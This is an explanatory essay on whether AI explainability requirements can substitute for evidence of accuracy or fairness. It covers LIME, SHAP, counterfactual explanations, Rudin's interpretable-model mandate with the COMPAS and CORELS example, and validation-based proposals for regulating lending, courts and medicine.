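# Explainability requirements for AI: can an explanation stand in for proof of accuracy or fairness?

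## What explanations, performance tests and fairness tests each measure

Explainability requirements oblige anyone who uses an AI system to decide about people to explain its output in terms people can understand. Lending had such rules long before lenders used machine learning. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its regulations require lenders to give refused applicants the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) reports that lawmakers, regulators and courts have meant this duty to help applicants improve their credit or correct mistakes, and to discourage discrimination by lenders who know they must state their reasons. India's central bank also requires the main reasons in writing, and the European Union has legislated a right to an explanation of certain high-risk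 decisions. Some newer proposals tie the requirement to how well a system predicts. Much of the argument is over whether an explanation can replace evidence that the system is accurate or fair.

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on 800 loan applications from 1970s Germany and tested it on another 200. One applicant wanted 5,096 Deutschmarks over 48 months. The model estimated the risk at 70%, above the researchers' limit of 25%, so the simulated decision was to refuse the loan. A language model then wrote the refusal letter. According to the letter, the length of the loan counted most against the applicant (approved applicants asked for about 18 months on average), followed by a checking account balance of under 200 marks, while the credit history helped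 a little.

Someone who received that letter might ask why the lender refused, how often its model is wrong, and whether it treats women or foreigners differently from everyone else. The letter helps answer only the first question. It contains no error rate or comparison between groups, and a longer letter about the same applicant would not add them. Measuring the error rate requires comparing predictions with what borrowers went on to do. The researchers did this on the 200 held-back applications and report an accuracy of 76%. To compare groups, someone has to count decisions and errors for each group separately.

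Statistical tests also miss things that an explanation can reveal. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) points out that statistics can find some discrimination that shows up only in aggregate, but cannot assign blame for a particular decision. A lender may be right 95% of the time and still have refused a particular applicant because of a typing error. The paper also describes a rarer kind of evidence, mathematical proof, which people already rely on when they trust encryption without asking for reasons or a track record.

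How much an explanation should cover also depends on who is asking. Staff of the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, discussed this in the FCA's *Explaining why the computer says 'no'* (2019). They expected a refused borrower to want a short summary of the main factors and of what to change next time. The manager responsible for the model would need to know much more about it, including whether anyone had tested it properly.

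### Black boxes and models that people can read

A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says this can happen because the formula is too complicated for anyone to grasp or because its owner keeps it secret. The German forest is too complicated, since anyone with the file could print out every tree but nobody could hold them all in mind. Even a ten-line scorecard is a black box to the applicant if the bank will not publish it.

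An interpretable model is simple or structured enough that people can follow how it computes its output. For data in tables, such as loan applications, the usual examples are short rule lists, small decision trees and point systems in which each answer adds or subtracts a whole number. What counts as interpretable depends on the field. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, doubt that anyone would find an image classifier interpretable merely because it used a few pixels. They also warn against assuming that people will trust a model once they can read it, since they may decide not to after reading it.

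A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces afterwards. It is usually an approximation, so its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches what the model computes, needs checking. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, contrast such accounts with explanations drawn from the decision process itself, and note that the recipient may be unable to tell which kind they have been given. The German letter involved a further step, in which a language model put the explanation method's output into prose. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) reports that financial institutions are experimenting with this arrangement for call-centre and compliance staff, and notes the risk that the prose will be plausible without being faithful to the model.

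### Three ways to explain the refusal

Post-hoc methods are common in finance. The survey behind the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of firms already used AI and 81% of those firms applied some explainability method, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) notes that research on credit scoring has concentrated on two such methods, LIME and SHAP. Lawyers have paid more attention to counterfactual explanations.

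*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple model around one case. For the loan, LIME would generate a few thousand applicants who resemble the real one, some with shorter loans and some with higher account balances, and run each through the forest. It would then fit a short linear formula to the forest's predictions, giving close lookalikes more weight than distant ones. The formula's coefficients, such as the points of risk for each extra month of the loan, are the explanation. In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where f is the black box, πₓ measures closeness to the case x, L is the misfit between g and f near x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites evidence that the results can be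 unstable, with small perturbations yielding different explanations for the same prediction.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for a particular loan applicant, and divides that difference among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for dividing it from game theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average predicted risk is 30% and only two inputs matter. Knowing only that the loan runs for 48 months moves the prediction to 50%, knowing only that the account is nearly empty moves it to 40%, and knowing both moves it to 70%. If the loan length is considered first, it is credited with 20 percentage points and the balance with the remaining 20. If the balance is considered first, it is credited with 10 points and the length with 30.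 SHAP averages over the possible orders, so the length gets 25 points and the balance 15, which add up to the 40 points between 30% and 70%. The number of orders grows very quickly as inputs are added, but for models built from decision trees, a faster method gives exact values.

A counterfactual explanation states what change in a person's data would have changed the decision. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. Ideally the change is as small as possible, with everything else held constant. Often several changes would work, and the most useful one to report may be one the person can actually make. Finding a counterfactual requires only the ability to rerun the model with different data, not knowledge of its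 internals. The German letter's closing advice, to ask for something closer to 18 months, is not a counterfactual explanation, though it looks like one. The language model worked from the applicant's data, the SHAP values and figures for accepted applicants, and its instructions did not include rerunning the forest with 18 months in place of 48.

LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals describe what the forest does with an application, but they contain no information about whether the applicant would have repaid. The term "local accuracy" can obscure this. Lundberg and Lee list it among the virtues of SHAP, meaning that the credits add up to the model's own output. This is a form of fidelity to the model, so an explanation can have it in full even when the model is badly wrong about the applicant.

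### Counting the errors

Predictive performance is how well a model's predictions match real outcomes on cases outside its training data. Validation means testing this performance on new data or in use, before and after deployment. The basic measures all come from one table of counts. The invented figures below cover 1,000 loan applicants in two groups of equal size.

| | All | Group A | Group B |
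|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, granted | 720 | 380 | 340 |
| Would repay, refused | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Would default, granted | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Would default, refused | 120 | 40 | 80 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the outcome, here 720 good loans plus 120 correct refusals out of 1,000, or 84%. The approval rate is the share of applicants who get a loan, 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Each of the two error rates is calculated only among people with the same outcome. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, count a granted loan as the positive decision, so the false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan, 80 out of 200, or 40%. The false negative rate is the share of reliable borrowers who are refused, 80 out of 800, or 10%. The two names swap if a model predicts default instead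 of repayment, so it helps to check which convention an author uses.

The lender's decisions are 84% accurate in each group, and four in five members of each group would repay. But the lender rejects 15% of the reliable borrowers in group B and only 5% of those in group A, and it approves 72% of group B and 88% of group A. Comparing decisions and errors across groups in this way is called outcome testing. If the lender's rule never mentions group membership, lawyers call a marked difference in outcomes between protected groups disparate impact. A refusal letter to one member of group B would not reveal this difference, because it explains only that person's decision.

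Real lenders cannot fill in the whole table because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. Performance tests therefore cannot measure the false negative rate, the figure that matters most to a wrongly refused applicant, and an explanation does not supply the missing data. The lender in the example would see only that 14% of its loans to group A and 6% of its loans to group B went bad. It could assume that everyone it refused would have defaulted, or that the pattern among its borrowers also holds for the people it refused. Mitchell and colleagues think such assumptions are convenient but unlikely to hold.

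The counts also depend on the limit the lender sets. With a stricter limit, the lender has fewer defaults but refuses more people who would have repaid. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, treat the choice as an ethical one about which mistakes to risk. Van den Bulck and colleagues set their limits to produce enough refusals for their statistics. At 25%, the forest refused 134 of the 200 test applicants. None of those 134 could tell from its accuracy figure alone how likely their own refusal was to be a mistake.

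### The model, the population and the users

Some properties depend only on the model, not on who applies. For example, the German forest does not take sex, age or foreign-worker status as an input. Anyone can confirm this from the list of inputs, and inspecting a small enough model can reveal much more, such as whether a larger income ever lowers the score. Claims like these can sometimes be backed by a guarantee, meaning evidence or proof that a stated property holds under stated conditions. However, they may matter less than they seem to. The Stanford course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes checking that race is not an input as the easiest test to do and the hardest to defend, because a postcode can carry much of the same information.

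Error rates depend on both the model and the population it is used on. Suppose a bank in another country buys the German forest and uses it unchanged. An applicant with the same data will get the same prediction and the same counterfactual explanation. But if people there usually repay long loans, the bank will reject many applicants who would have repaid, and the explanations won't show this.

An explanation can give reason to doubt a measured accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. LIME, their explanation method, showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-back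 messages had the same pattern, but messages from elsewhere would not. The explanation therefore gave good reason to doubt that the classifier would be 94% accurate on other messages, though it could not show what the accuracy would be.

Whether an explanation improves decisions depends on the model and on how people use the explanation. Finding out whether it helps a loan officer catch more mistakes, or an applicant spot a wrong entry in her file, requires an experiment with people. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports an experiment that compared ways of explaining an AI system's role in credit decisions by their effect on people's judgement, confidence and comprehension. An explanation with perfect fidelity to the model could still fail such a test if readers misunderstood it or trusted it too much.

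The dispute over explainability requirements depends on whether an explanation can establish facts about the model alone, its error rates in a population, or better decisions by the people who use it. Rudin would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs as well. Others would judge AI by rigorous tests of its results, without insisting on an explanation, as doctors judge drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands. Defenders of a right to explanation reply that institutions owe people reasons they can understand and contest, however accurate the system is. A fourth view, which the FCA and Bank of England staff called "sufficient interpretability", would fit the explanation required to the stakes, the audience and the loss in performance.

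## The case for allowing black boxes only when no interpretable model performs as well

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has proposed two rules for AI in high-stakes decisions. The first, a mandate, would forbid deploying a black box for certain decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. The second, weaker rule would allow the black box but require the organisation to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. For example, a lender using a neural network would have to publish the accuracy of a scorecard or rule list next to the network's, so outsiders could judge whether the difference justified using the network. Rudin thinks this duty might have much the same effect as the mandate. Organisations would have to try interpretable methods to comply, and would risk criticism if they tried them carelessly.

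Explaining a black box afterwards would satisfy neither rule. Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations are often unfaithful to the model, and that a law requiring only an explanation encourages poor ones. Her example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which she says leaves it unclear whether an explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

The mandate would do little harm if interpretable models usually performed as well as black boxes, and Rudin believes they often do when the data come in tables of meaningful inputs such as age or income. She reasons that when data are limited, many quite different models may come close to the best accuracy. If this group of models, called the Rashomon set, is large and varied, she argues, it probably includes one simple enough to read. She adds that people can improve a model they understand. When she helped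 to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but the team made larger gains by reading the results, then correcting the data and dropping false assumptions.

Rudin thinks the mandate could stop companies from selling secret models that predict reoffending, and possibly credit risk. But she also thinks that applying it too broadly could drive industry out of fields where machine learning might do good. She accepts that some high-stakes tasks may need a complete black box, although she had not come across such a task in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

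### COMPAS and a three-rule list

Her main example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a proprietary score that American courts have used in bail, parole and sentencing decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The alternative comes from an algorithm called CORELS, which Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, developed with Rudin as a co-author. The whole model fits in four lines:

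1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list uses only age, sex and the number of prior offences. It predicts no arrest for a 30-year-old with three priors, but an arrest for one with four. A defence lawyer can see that cut-off and argue about it. COMPAS starts from a questionnaire of more than 130 items, including questions about money troubles, drugs in the neighbourhood and whether a parent ever went to prison. Its owner, equivant (formerly Northpointe), keeps the formula secret.

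CORELS searches for the rule list f that minimises error(f) + λ × (number of rules in f), where error(f) is the share of training cases the list gets wrong and λ is a fixed penalty for each rule. The researchers set λ at 0.005 for this task, so an extra rule was worth adding only if it reduced the training error by at least half a percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS builds lists one rule at a time. For each partial list, it calculates a lower bound on the total for any longer list that starts with the same rules. If that bound is already worse than the total for the best complete list so far, CORELS discards the partial list and every list that extends it. When nothing remains to check, the best list found provably has the lowest total on the training data of all the lists that the available conditions could form.

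Angelino and colleagues compared the two systems on 6,907 people whom officials in Broward County, Florida, had scored with COMPAS before trial in 2013 and 2014. They counted a COMPAS score of five or more out of ten as a prediction of reoffending. On people left out of the training data, rule lists like the one above were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time. Since 46% of the people faced a new charge within two years, predicting "no" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time. Both systems wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants and missed it more often for white defendants, the pattern that led the news organisation ProPublica to call COMPAS biased.

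The result makes it hard to defend paying for COMPAS on grounds of accuracy, at least in Broward County. It is weaker evidence that short rule lists can replace complex models, because COMPAS did not come from machine learning, and Rudin concludes from its documentation that it would be interpretable if its owner, equivant, published it. So equivant could comply with the mandate by releasing the formula, without changing anyone's score. However, Angelino and colleagues also tried more complex methods on the same records, including random forests, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy.

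Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported an important error in ProPublica's two-year files, which Angelino and colleagues used. Because both systems were evaluated on the same records, the error probably casts more doubt on the 66% figure than on the finding that they performed about equally.

### Mistakes on the form

Rudin also argues that the more answers a system needs, the more often someone will enter one wrongly. Suppose staff enter 130 answers for each defendant and get each one wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. About 73% of forms would then contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With the rule list's three inputs, about 3% of forms would.

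The company, equivant, disputes the number of inputs. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a 2018 reply to a different study, it says that most of the 137 questionnaire items assess a defendant's needs and that the risk score uses only six inputs. If so, at the same error rate, about 6% of forms would contain a mistake that could affect the score. Outsiders cannot easily check the company's claim while the formula is secret.

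Many mistakes would not change the result. In the rule list, entering six priors as five changes nothing, but entering four as three can reverse the prediction. Errors also occur with short forms. Angelino and colleagues note that officials have miscalculated the Public Safety Assessment, a published score with nine factors, in serious criminal cases. But someone scored with a published formula can correct a wrong entry and recalculate the score. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, by Rudin, Wang and Coker, reports that people with long criminal histories have sometimes received low COMPAS scores. Without the formula, an outsider has trouble telling whether a typing error or the model is responsible.

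A judge also needs to know what a score leaves out. Rudin says that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to weigh separately, and she suspects that many judges do not know it is left out. Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, reproduce a point system from New Mexico. Its items include two points for being 22 or younger, three for having had another charge pending and one for a prior felony conviction, and the maximum score is 13. This system also leaves out the current charge, but anyone who reads the list can see that.

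### What counts as interpretable, and as the same performance

To enforce the mandate, a regulator would have to decide which models count as interpretable. Rudin wants a broad definition. For photographs of birds, she accepts a neural network that identifies the species by comparing parts of the picture with parts of its training images, because it actually bases its prediction on those comparisons. A broad definition makes it easier to find a model that qualifies, but the regulator would still have to reject some models.

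One difficulty is deciding when a model is too large to count as interpretable. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) point out in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that a decision tree may stop being understandable if it grows large enough. According to Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026), Garrett and Rudin define interpretable systems as those that set out the factors and weights behind their predictions. A linear formula with 100 terms would meet that definition, but Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) think such a formula would be impossible to grasp, as they write in *Explainable AI Policy*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. A regulator could cap the number of terms or rules in each field, though any cap would exclude some slightly longer models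 that people could still follow.

The regulator would also need to set a margin within which two models count as having "the same performance", because their accuracy is almost never identical. In an invented example, a hospital tests a black box and an interpretable model on the same 10,000 cases. Both are right on 8,100 and both are wrong on 1,160. The black box alone is right on 400, and the interpretable model alone on 340. The black box is therefore 85.0% accurate and the interpretable model 84.4%, a gap of 0.6 percentage points.

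A different 10,000 cases would give a somewhat different gap. The uncertainty comes mainly from the 740 cases on which the models' results differed, and the standard error of the gap is

√(400 + 340 − (400 − 340)² / 10,000) / 10,000 ≈ 0.0027,

or 0.27 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 0.6, from about 0.07 to 1.13 points. If the regulator tolerates a loss of up to one point, the test leaves equivalence unproven, since the true gap could plausibly be 1.13. If the regulator tolerates 1.5 points, the test establishes equivalence.

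A regulator cannot set the margin from statistics alone, because the importance of a gap in accuracy depends on what the mistakes do to people. A gap of 0.6 percentage points means 60 more wrong results in every 10,000 cases. Accuracy also gives all mistakes the same weight, so a regulator might want separate margins for missed illnesses and false alarms.

Testing whether the difference is statistically significant can't replace choosing a margin, because the result also depends on the number of cases. In the example, the difference is significant because the interval excludes zero, so the hospital could keep its black box for an advantage that might be less than a tenth of a point. With 1,000 cases in the same proportions, the interval would run from about −1.1 to 2.3 points, and the difference would no longer be significant even though the black box might be two points better. A company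 that wanted to sell a simple model could then pass by testing it on very few cases.

### Who has to search, and who has to prove it

In the hospital example, the test results don't establish whether the interpretable model is within the one-point margin of the black box, so the outcome depends on whether a critic must prove that it is or the hospital must prove that it isn't. If the proportions stayed the same, it would take about 18,000 test cases to bring the top of the interval below one point.

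Rudin originally proposed holding companies accountable if an equally accurate interpretable model existed, but did not specify how hard they had to look for one. Rudin and colleagues later restated the proposal to require deployers to prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. They expect that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for high-stakes decisions.

Proving that no interpretable model performs as well as a black box is much harder than producing one that does. CORELS can do something close to this for rule lists, by certifying that no list built from the chosen conditions has a lower total of training errors plus a penalty for each rule. The certificate does not cover other types of model, such as scorecards, conditions nobody thought to include, or accuracy on new cases. In practice, a regulator would have to accept a reasonable search and specify what that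 involves, such as which types of model to try and how much effort to put into each.

The reporting duty requires the organisation only to publish its results, not to prove that no interpretable model performs as well. But an organisation that wants to keep its black box has little reason to get good results from an interpretable model. Rudin herself complains that machine-learning researchers often put more effort into tuning their own methods than the ones they compare them with. Outsiders could expose a half-hearted attempt if they had the data. They had it for Broward County because ProPublica had released it. A bank's loan records are usually confidential, so a regulator would probably have to run the check itself or appoint someone to do it.

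### The cost of the search

Interpretable models can take more computing and more knowledge of the field than black boxes, and Rudin acknowledges that many organisations have nobody trained to build them. She replies that for high-stakes decisions, analysts' time and computing time cost less than a flawed or overcomplicated model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) goes further, arguing that there is often "no excuse" for continuing to use black boxes because researchers can now find the Rashomon set for a dataset.

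Crook and colleagues approach the question from requirements engineering, the study of what a system must do and how to balance competing demands on it. They find gaps in Rudin's reasoning, though they do not directly reject her conclusion. They say she has not justified the Rashomon argument's assumptions that the sets are usually large and that large sets contain simple models. Even if a good simple model exists, developers may not find it in a reasonable time. No known method, for instance, finds the best decision tree quickly in every case.

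Rudin answers the last point by arguing that problems that are hard in the worst case can still be manageable in practice. CORELS took less than a minute on the Broward data. That is good evidence that the search is quick for a few thousand records with a handful of inputs, but it does not show that it would be quick for a hospital's scans.

Crook and colleagues' doubts that simple models can match black boxes are also strongest for scans and text. Rudin argues that if a black box can exploit a subtle pattern, an interpretable model might find and use it too. Crook and colleagues reply that researchers spent decades designing inputs for image and language systems by hand, without adequate results, before neural networks learned better ones from the data. Rudin can point to the bird classifier, which was about as accurate as the network it was adapted from. However, it still relies on a neural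 network to judge which parts of two pictures are alike, so it is an exception only if "interpretable" is defined broadly enough to include such models.

Crook and colleagues also argue that if a team spends a year refining an interpretable model, the fair comparison is with a black box that a team has spent a year improving and learning to explain. They propose treating time as a third quantity to trade off against performance and explainability. The mandate, however, depends on whether an equally good interpretable model exists, regardless of how long it would take to find.

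A developer might not have to use one model for every case. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) describes a system that sends each case to an interpretable model first and uses a black box only if the simple model cannot decide. The premise is that a black box with the best overall accuracy may have little or no advantage on some kinds of case. Rudin's mandate is based on each model's overall performance, so it could permit a black box for everyone even if a short rule list would do as well for half of them. A regulator could prevent this by applying the mandate separately to groups of cases, but that would require more tests and more margins.

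### The loss of profit

Companies may stop developing models if they have to reveal them. Rudin agrees that an interpretable model could destroy the profits of a company that charges for each prediction, and she thinks only policy can solve this problem. She suggests paying the developer a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. Academics and charitable foundations might also develop interpretable models because of their public value.

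Rudin doubts that society would lose out every time a transparency requirement kept a product from being developed. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google showed air-quality predictions from BreezoMeter's proprietary model, which rated the air as good when several other models rated it as dangerous. Rudin suggests that BreezoMeter might never have developed the technology if it had been required to make its models transparent, and notes that the US government's free air-quality index would have given a reliable result. She also thinks secrecy lets companies escape the consequences of their mistakes. For example, an error in a complicated score may keep someone in prison for extra years without affecting the company that sold it.

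Garrett and Rudin add that governments should not pay for a black box without substantial evidence that it outperforms the interpretable alternatives. They cite simple tools that researchers have built for public use, including a screening form to help police forecast domestic violence. This reply works best for courts and police forces, which can commission a model and publish it. It is less convincing for lending, where each bank pays for its own model and hopes to choose borrowers better than its rivals.

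Some companies also defend secrecy as a way to stop people from gaming the system. Rudin thinks a well-designed score should still work when made public, because people should have to become more creditworthy to raise their credit score. If they can raise it in other ways, the score probably measures the wrong things.

### From proposal to law

Witzel and colleagues want policy makers to distinguish ordinary explainability requirements from requirements for interpretable models, which they found policy documents rarely do. They think post-hoc explanations should be a last resort, if allowed at all, in fields such as law enforcement, finance and healthcare, and that governments should define "no-go" zones where such explanations are unacceptable. For high-stakes decisions, they would explicitly require models that are explainable from the start.

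They are less satisfied than Rudin with existing interpretable models, which they say become unreadable at the sizes many real tasks require. Their solution is a technique called Fiins, which selects a few inputs, usually three to seven, before anyone builds the model. They conclude that it is now always possible to construct an interpretable model. All three authors work for PolyML, the company whose method they are promoting. Their conclusion does not follow, because Fiins identifies only which inputs a model uses, and a neural network can combine even five inputs in a way nobody can understand.

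Garrett and Rudin have drafted the most detailed legal version of the idea for criminal justice in the United States. They would require interpretable AI for most uses in police investigations and create a strong presumption in its favour in court. The government would need something like a compelling state interest to overcome that presumption. They mention national security as a possible case, and accept that future black boxes might perform better by a large enough margin to qualify. This is stricter than Rudin's mandate, which would permit a black box as soon as it outperformed every interpretable model. They would also require validation by law, so an interpretable model would still have to be shown to work on adequate data.

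No regulator appears to have adopted either of Rudin's proposals, and no known bill contains one. In 2024 Garrett and Rudin knew of no proposed legislation that would require law enforcement to use AI that was both interpretable and validated. They praised a Washington State law on facial recognition for its rules on testing and accountability, but noted that it allows black boxes. Duke Law reported in March 2026 that Garrett was still urging governments to choose interpretable systems.

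## The case for testing performance instead of requiring explanations

Garrett and Rudin want courts and police forces to use models that are both interpretable and validated. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that medicine should insist on validation but not require every model to be interpretable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is certain why lithium steadies people's moods, but doctors kept using both drugs because patients got better.

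London adds that treatments based on plausible explanations have sometimes hurt patients. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. Many people also expected vitamins to protect against cancer. In one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, but the researchers stopped the trial early because more of those taking them got lung cancer and died than in the control group.

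Doctors' judgement is also hard to inspect. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in a drug trial, the doctor adjusts the treatment from experience, and an equally good doctor might adjust it differently. London sees no reason to hold software to a stricter standard, especially as software is easier to test. If a black box detects the tumour in 910 of 1,000 cancer patients' scans and an interpretable model detects it in 880, a hospital that chooses the interpretable model misses 30 more tumours. London considers a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless patients get some other benefit in return.

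The comparison with drugs sets a demanding standard, because a new drug has to improve patients' health in trials, and a good score on stored records is much weaker evidence. London accepts this and would have developers test a system on several datasets, then compare it with standard care in trials that measure patients' health. Hospitals would use it only for the tasks on which it had passed these tests, and would keep auditing it. The argument applies only where people know little about causes. Engineers know why bridges stand up, so it is reasonable to expect them to explain their designs.

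### Interpretability as a means to other ends

*Against Interpretability* (2020), by the philosopher Maya Krishnan, questions whether there is a "black box problem" at all. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it to achieve some other aim. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) disputes Krishnan's conclusion but sets out the argument in detail, describing three such aims. The first is to justify believing an output, and Krishnan thinks a reliable process does this. The second is to prevent discrimination, which people can look for by comparing outcomes across groups. The third is to settle disagreements between a model and a human expert, for which Krishnan suggests it is enough to know which inputs the model considered.

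Krishnan also distinguishes the cause of an output from a justification for it. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing *Against Interpretability*, quotes Krishnan's comparison to asking someone the reason for their answer and being told how their neurons are firing. That account could be true without giving anyone a reason to accept the answer. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning interpretability, and the suggestion about disagreements looks like the weakest part of the argument. Buijsman notes that in experiments, lists of important inputs have done little to improve people's decisions.

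Reliabilism, a theory in the philosophy of knowledge, holds that people can be justified in a belief if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if they cannot say how the process works. Vallor and Wu (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, think that people already take this view of machine learning without saying so.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a version of this argument for medicine. They imagine a program, dose-AI, that calculates doses of chemotherapy. They argue that staff can justifiably believe a dose is right if the program is reliable, whether or not anyone can follow the calculation. If a second program explains the first, staff need a reason to believe the second program too, and using a third to explain the second would raise the same problem.

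This objection applies to post-hoc explanations but not to interpretable models, which need no second program to explain them. It is not decisive even against post-hoc explanations, since a reliabilist could trust an explanation method with a good record of fidelity. Durán and Jongsma themselves suggest that transparency can contribute to the evidence that a system is reliable.

Besides past success, advocates of testing performance want to know whether a program's results hold up when the model is changed, how it has performed in other places and what experts think of it. Durán (2025) adds in *Beyond transparency* that a reliable system must tend to be right across a suitable range of cases, so a lucky run does not count. Even a reliable prediction doesn't settle what to do. If a program warns that a premature baby may develop sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another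 waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

### What post-hoc explanations deliver

*The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) argues that post-hoc explanations do not provide the understanding that lawmakers want from them. For example, a 2022 Canadian bill would have entitled people to "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". But LIME, a post-hoc method, describes its own simple model, and other simple models could give the same answer for different reasons. Babic and Cohen call such explanations "fool's gold" because they may not show why the black box decided as it did, and so cannot help anyone plan or decide whom to blame.

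Babic, Cohen and Savulescu point out in a later paper, *Justifiability and AI* (2026), that a straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere. An invented example shows how this could mislead a loan applicant. Steve earns £20,000, a black box puts his risk of default at 50%, and the lender's limit is 25%. LIME correctly reports that, near his income, each extra £1,000 lowers the predicted risk by two points, so Steve works out that he needs another £12,500. But the black box gives no credit for income above £25,000, and when he reapplies with the higher income, his predicted risk has fallen only to 40%. A counterfactual explanation would have avoided this mistake, because finding one means rerunning the black box itself.

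Babic and Cohen do not conclude that testing alone is enough. They favour interpretable models where these work well, and think society should openly weigh any loss of accuracy. The 2026 paper argues that people can trust a black box if it is reliable and "justifiable", meaning that there is an acceptable ethical case for how it distributes benefits and harms. People trust paracetamol, though how it works is still partly unknown, because they trust the trials and the regulators. But they would lose trust in a simple, fully published formula for allocating donor organs if it penalised patients who drove red sports cars.

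### The 2025 proposal for validation

*Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) proposes making validation central to AI regulation. It classifies systems by whether people can explain them and whether they are valid, meaning that their outputs are reliable, consistent and robust.

| | Explainable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | Reliable and understandable, but often limited to simpler models or low stakes, such as regression models for managing stock | Reliable but hard to question, as with many deep-learning systems |
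| **Not valid** | Understandable but unproven; suitable for supervised trials and not for high-stakes use | Unreliable and hard to diagnose; needs audits and stress tests before use, and sometimes a ban |

Rudin's mandate would rule out some valid but opaque systems that Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel would allow under supervision. Under their proposal, developers would have to test high-stakes systems before release and during use, and independent bodies would check the results. Public money would pay for shared datasets and computing so smaller companies could afford the tests. Strict liability would make developers pay for harm even if nobody could prove carelessness, which would give them a reason to test thoroughly. Developers would still have to invest in explainability where the cost was reasonable and the benefit significant.

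The liability rule has a gap, because an injured person may still need to show that the system caused the harm, which can be difficult when nobody knows why it produced its output. The grid also makes validity look like a fixed property of a system, although a model can be valid in one hospital and not in another. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel acknowledge that researchers still need to work out how far anyone can establish validity in systems that change.

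### What a validation rule has to specify

A rule that only requires developers to "validate the system" would let them choose an easy test. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) would require an institution to state exactly what it claims to know about people and defend that claim with evidence. In the paper's hypothetical example, an employer rejects applicants whom a model predicts will leave within a year, and managers describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence. Even if the model predicts departures well, it has not measured diligence, since people also leave because of bad working conditions or better offers. The employer would have to withdraw the claim about diligence and show separately that rejecting people with low scores improves recruitment.

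The rule must also specify the population and the source of the outcome labels. Mukundan and colleagues give the detection of diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs as an example of a well-defined task. The disease leaves visible signs, and specialists can agree on a standard for grading them. But testing against that standard supports using the system only to detect the disease. A clinic that wanted to use it to guide treatment would need further tests with its own patients.

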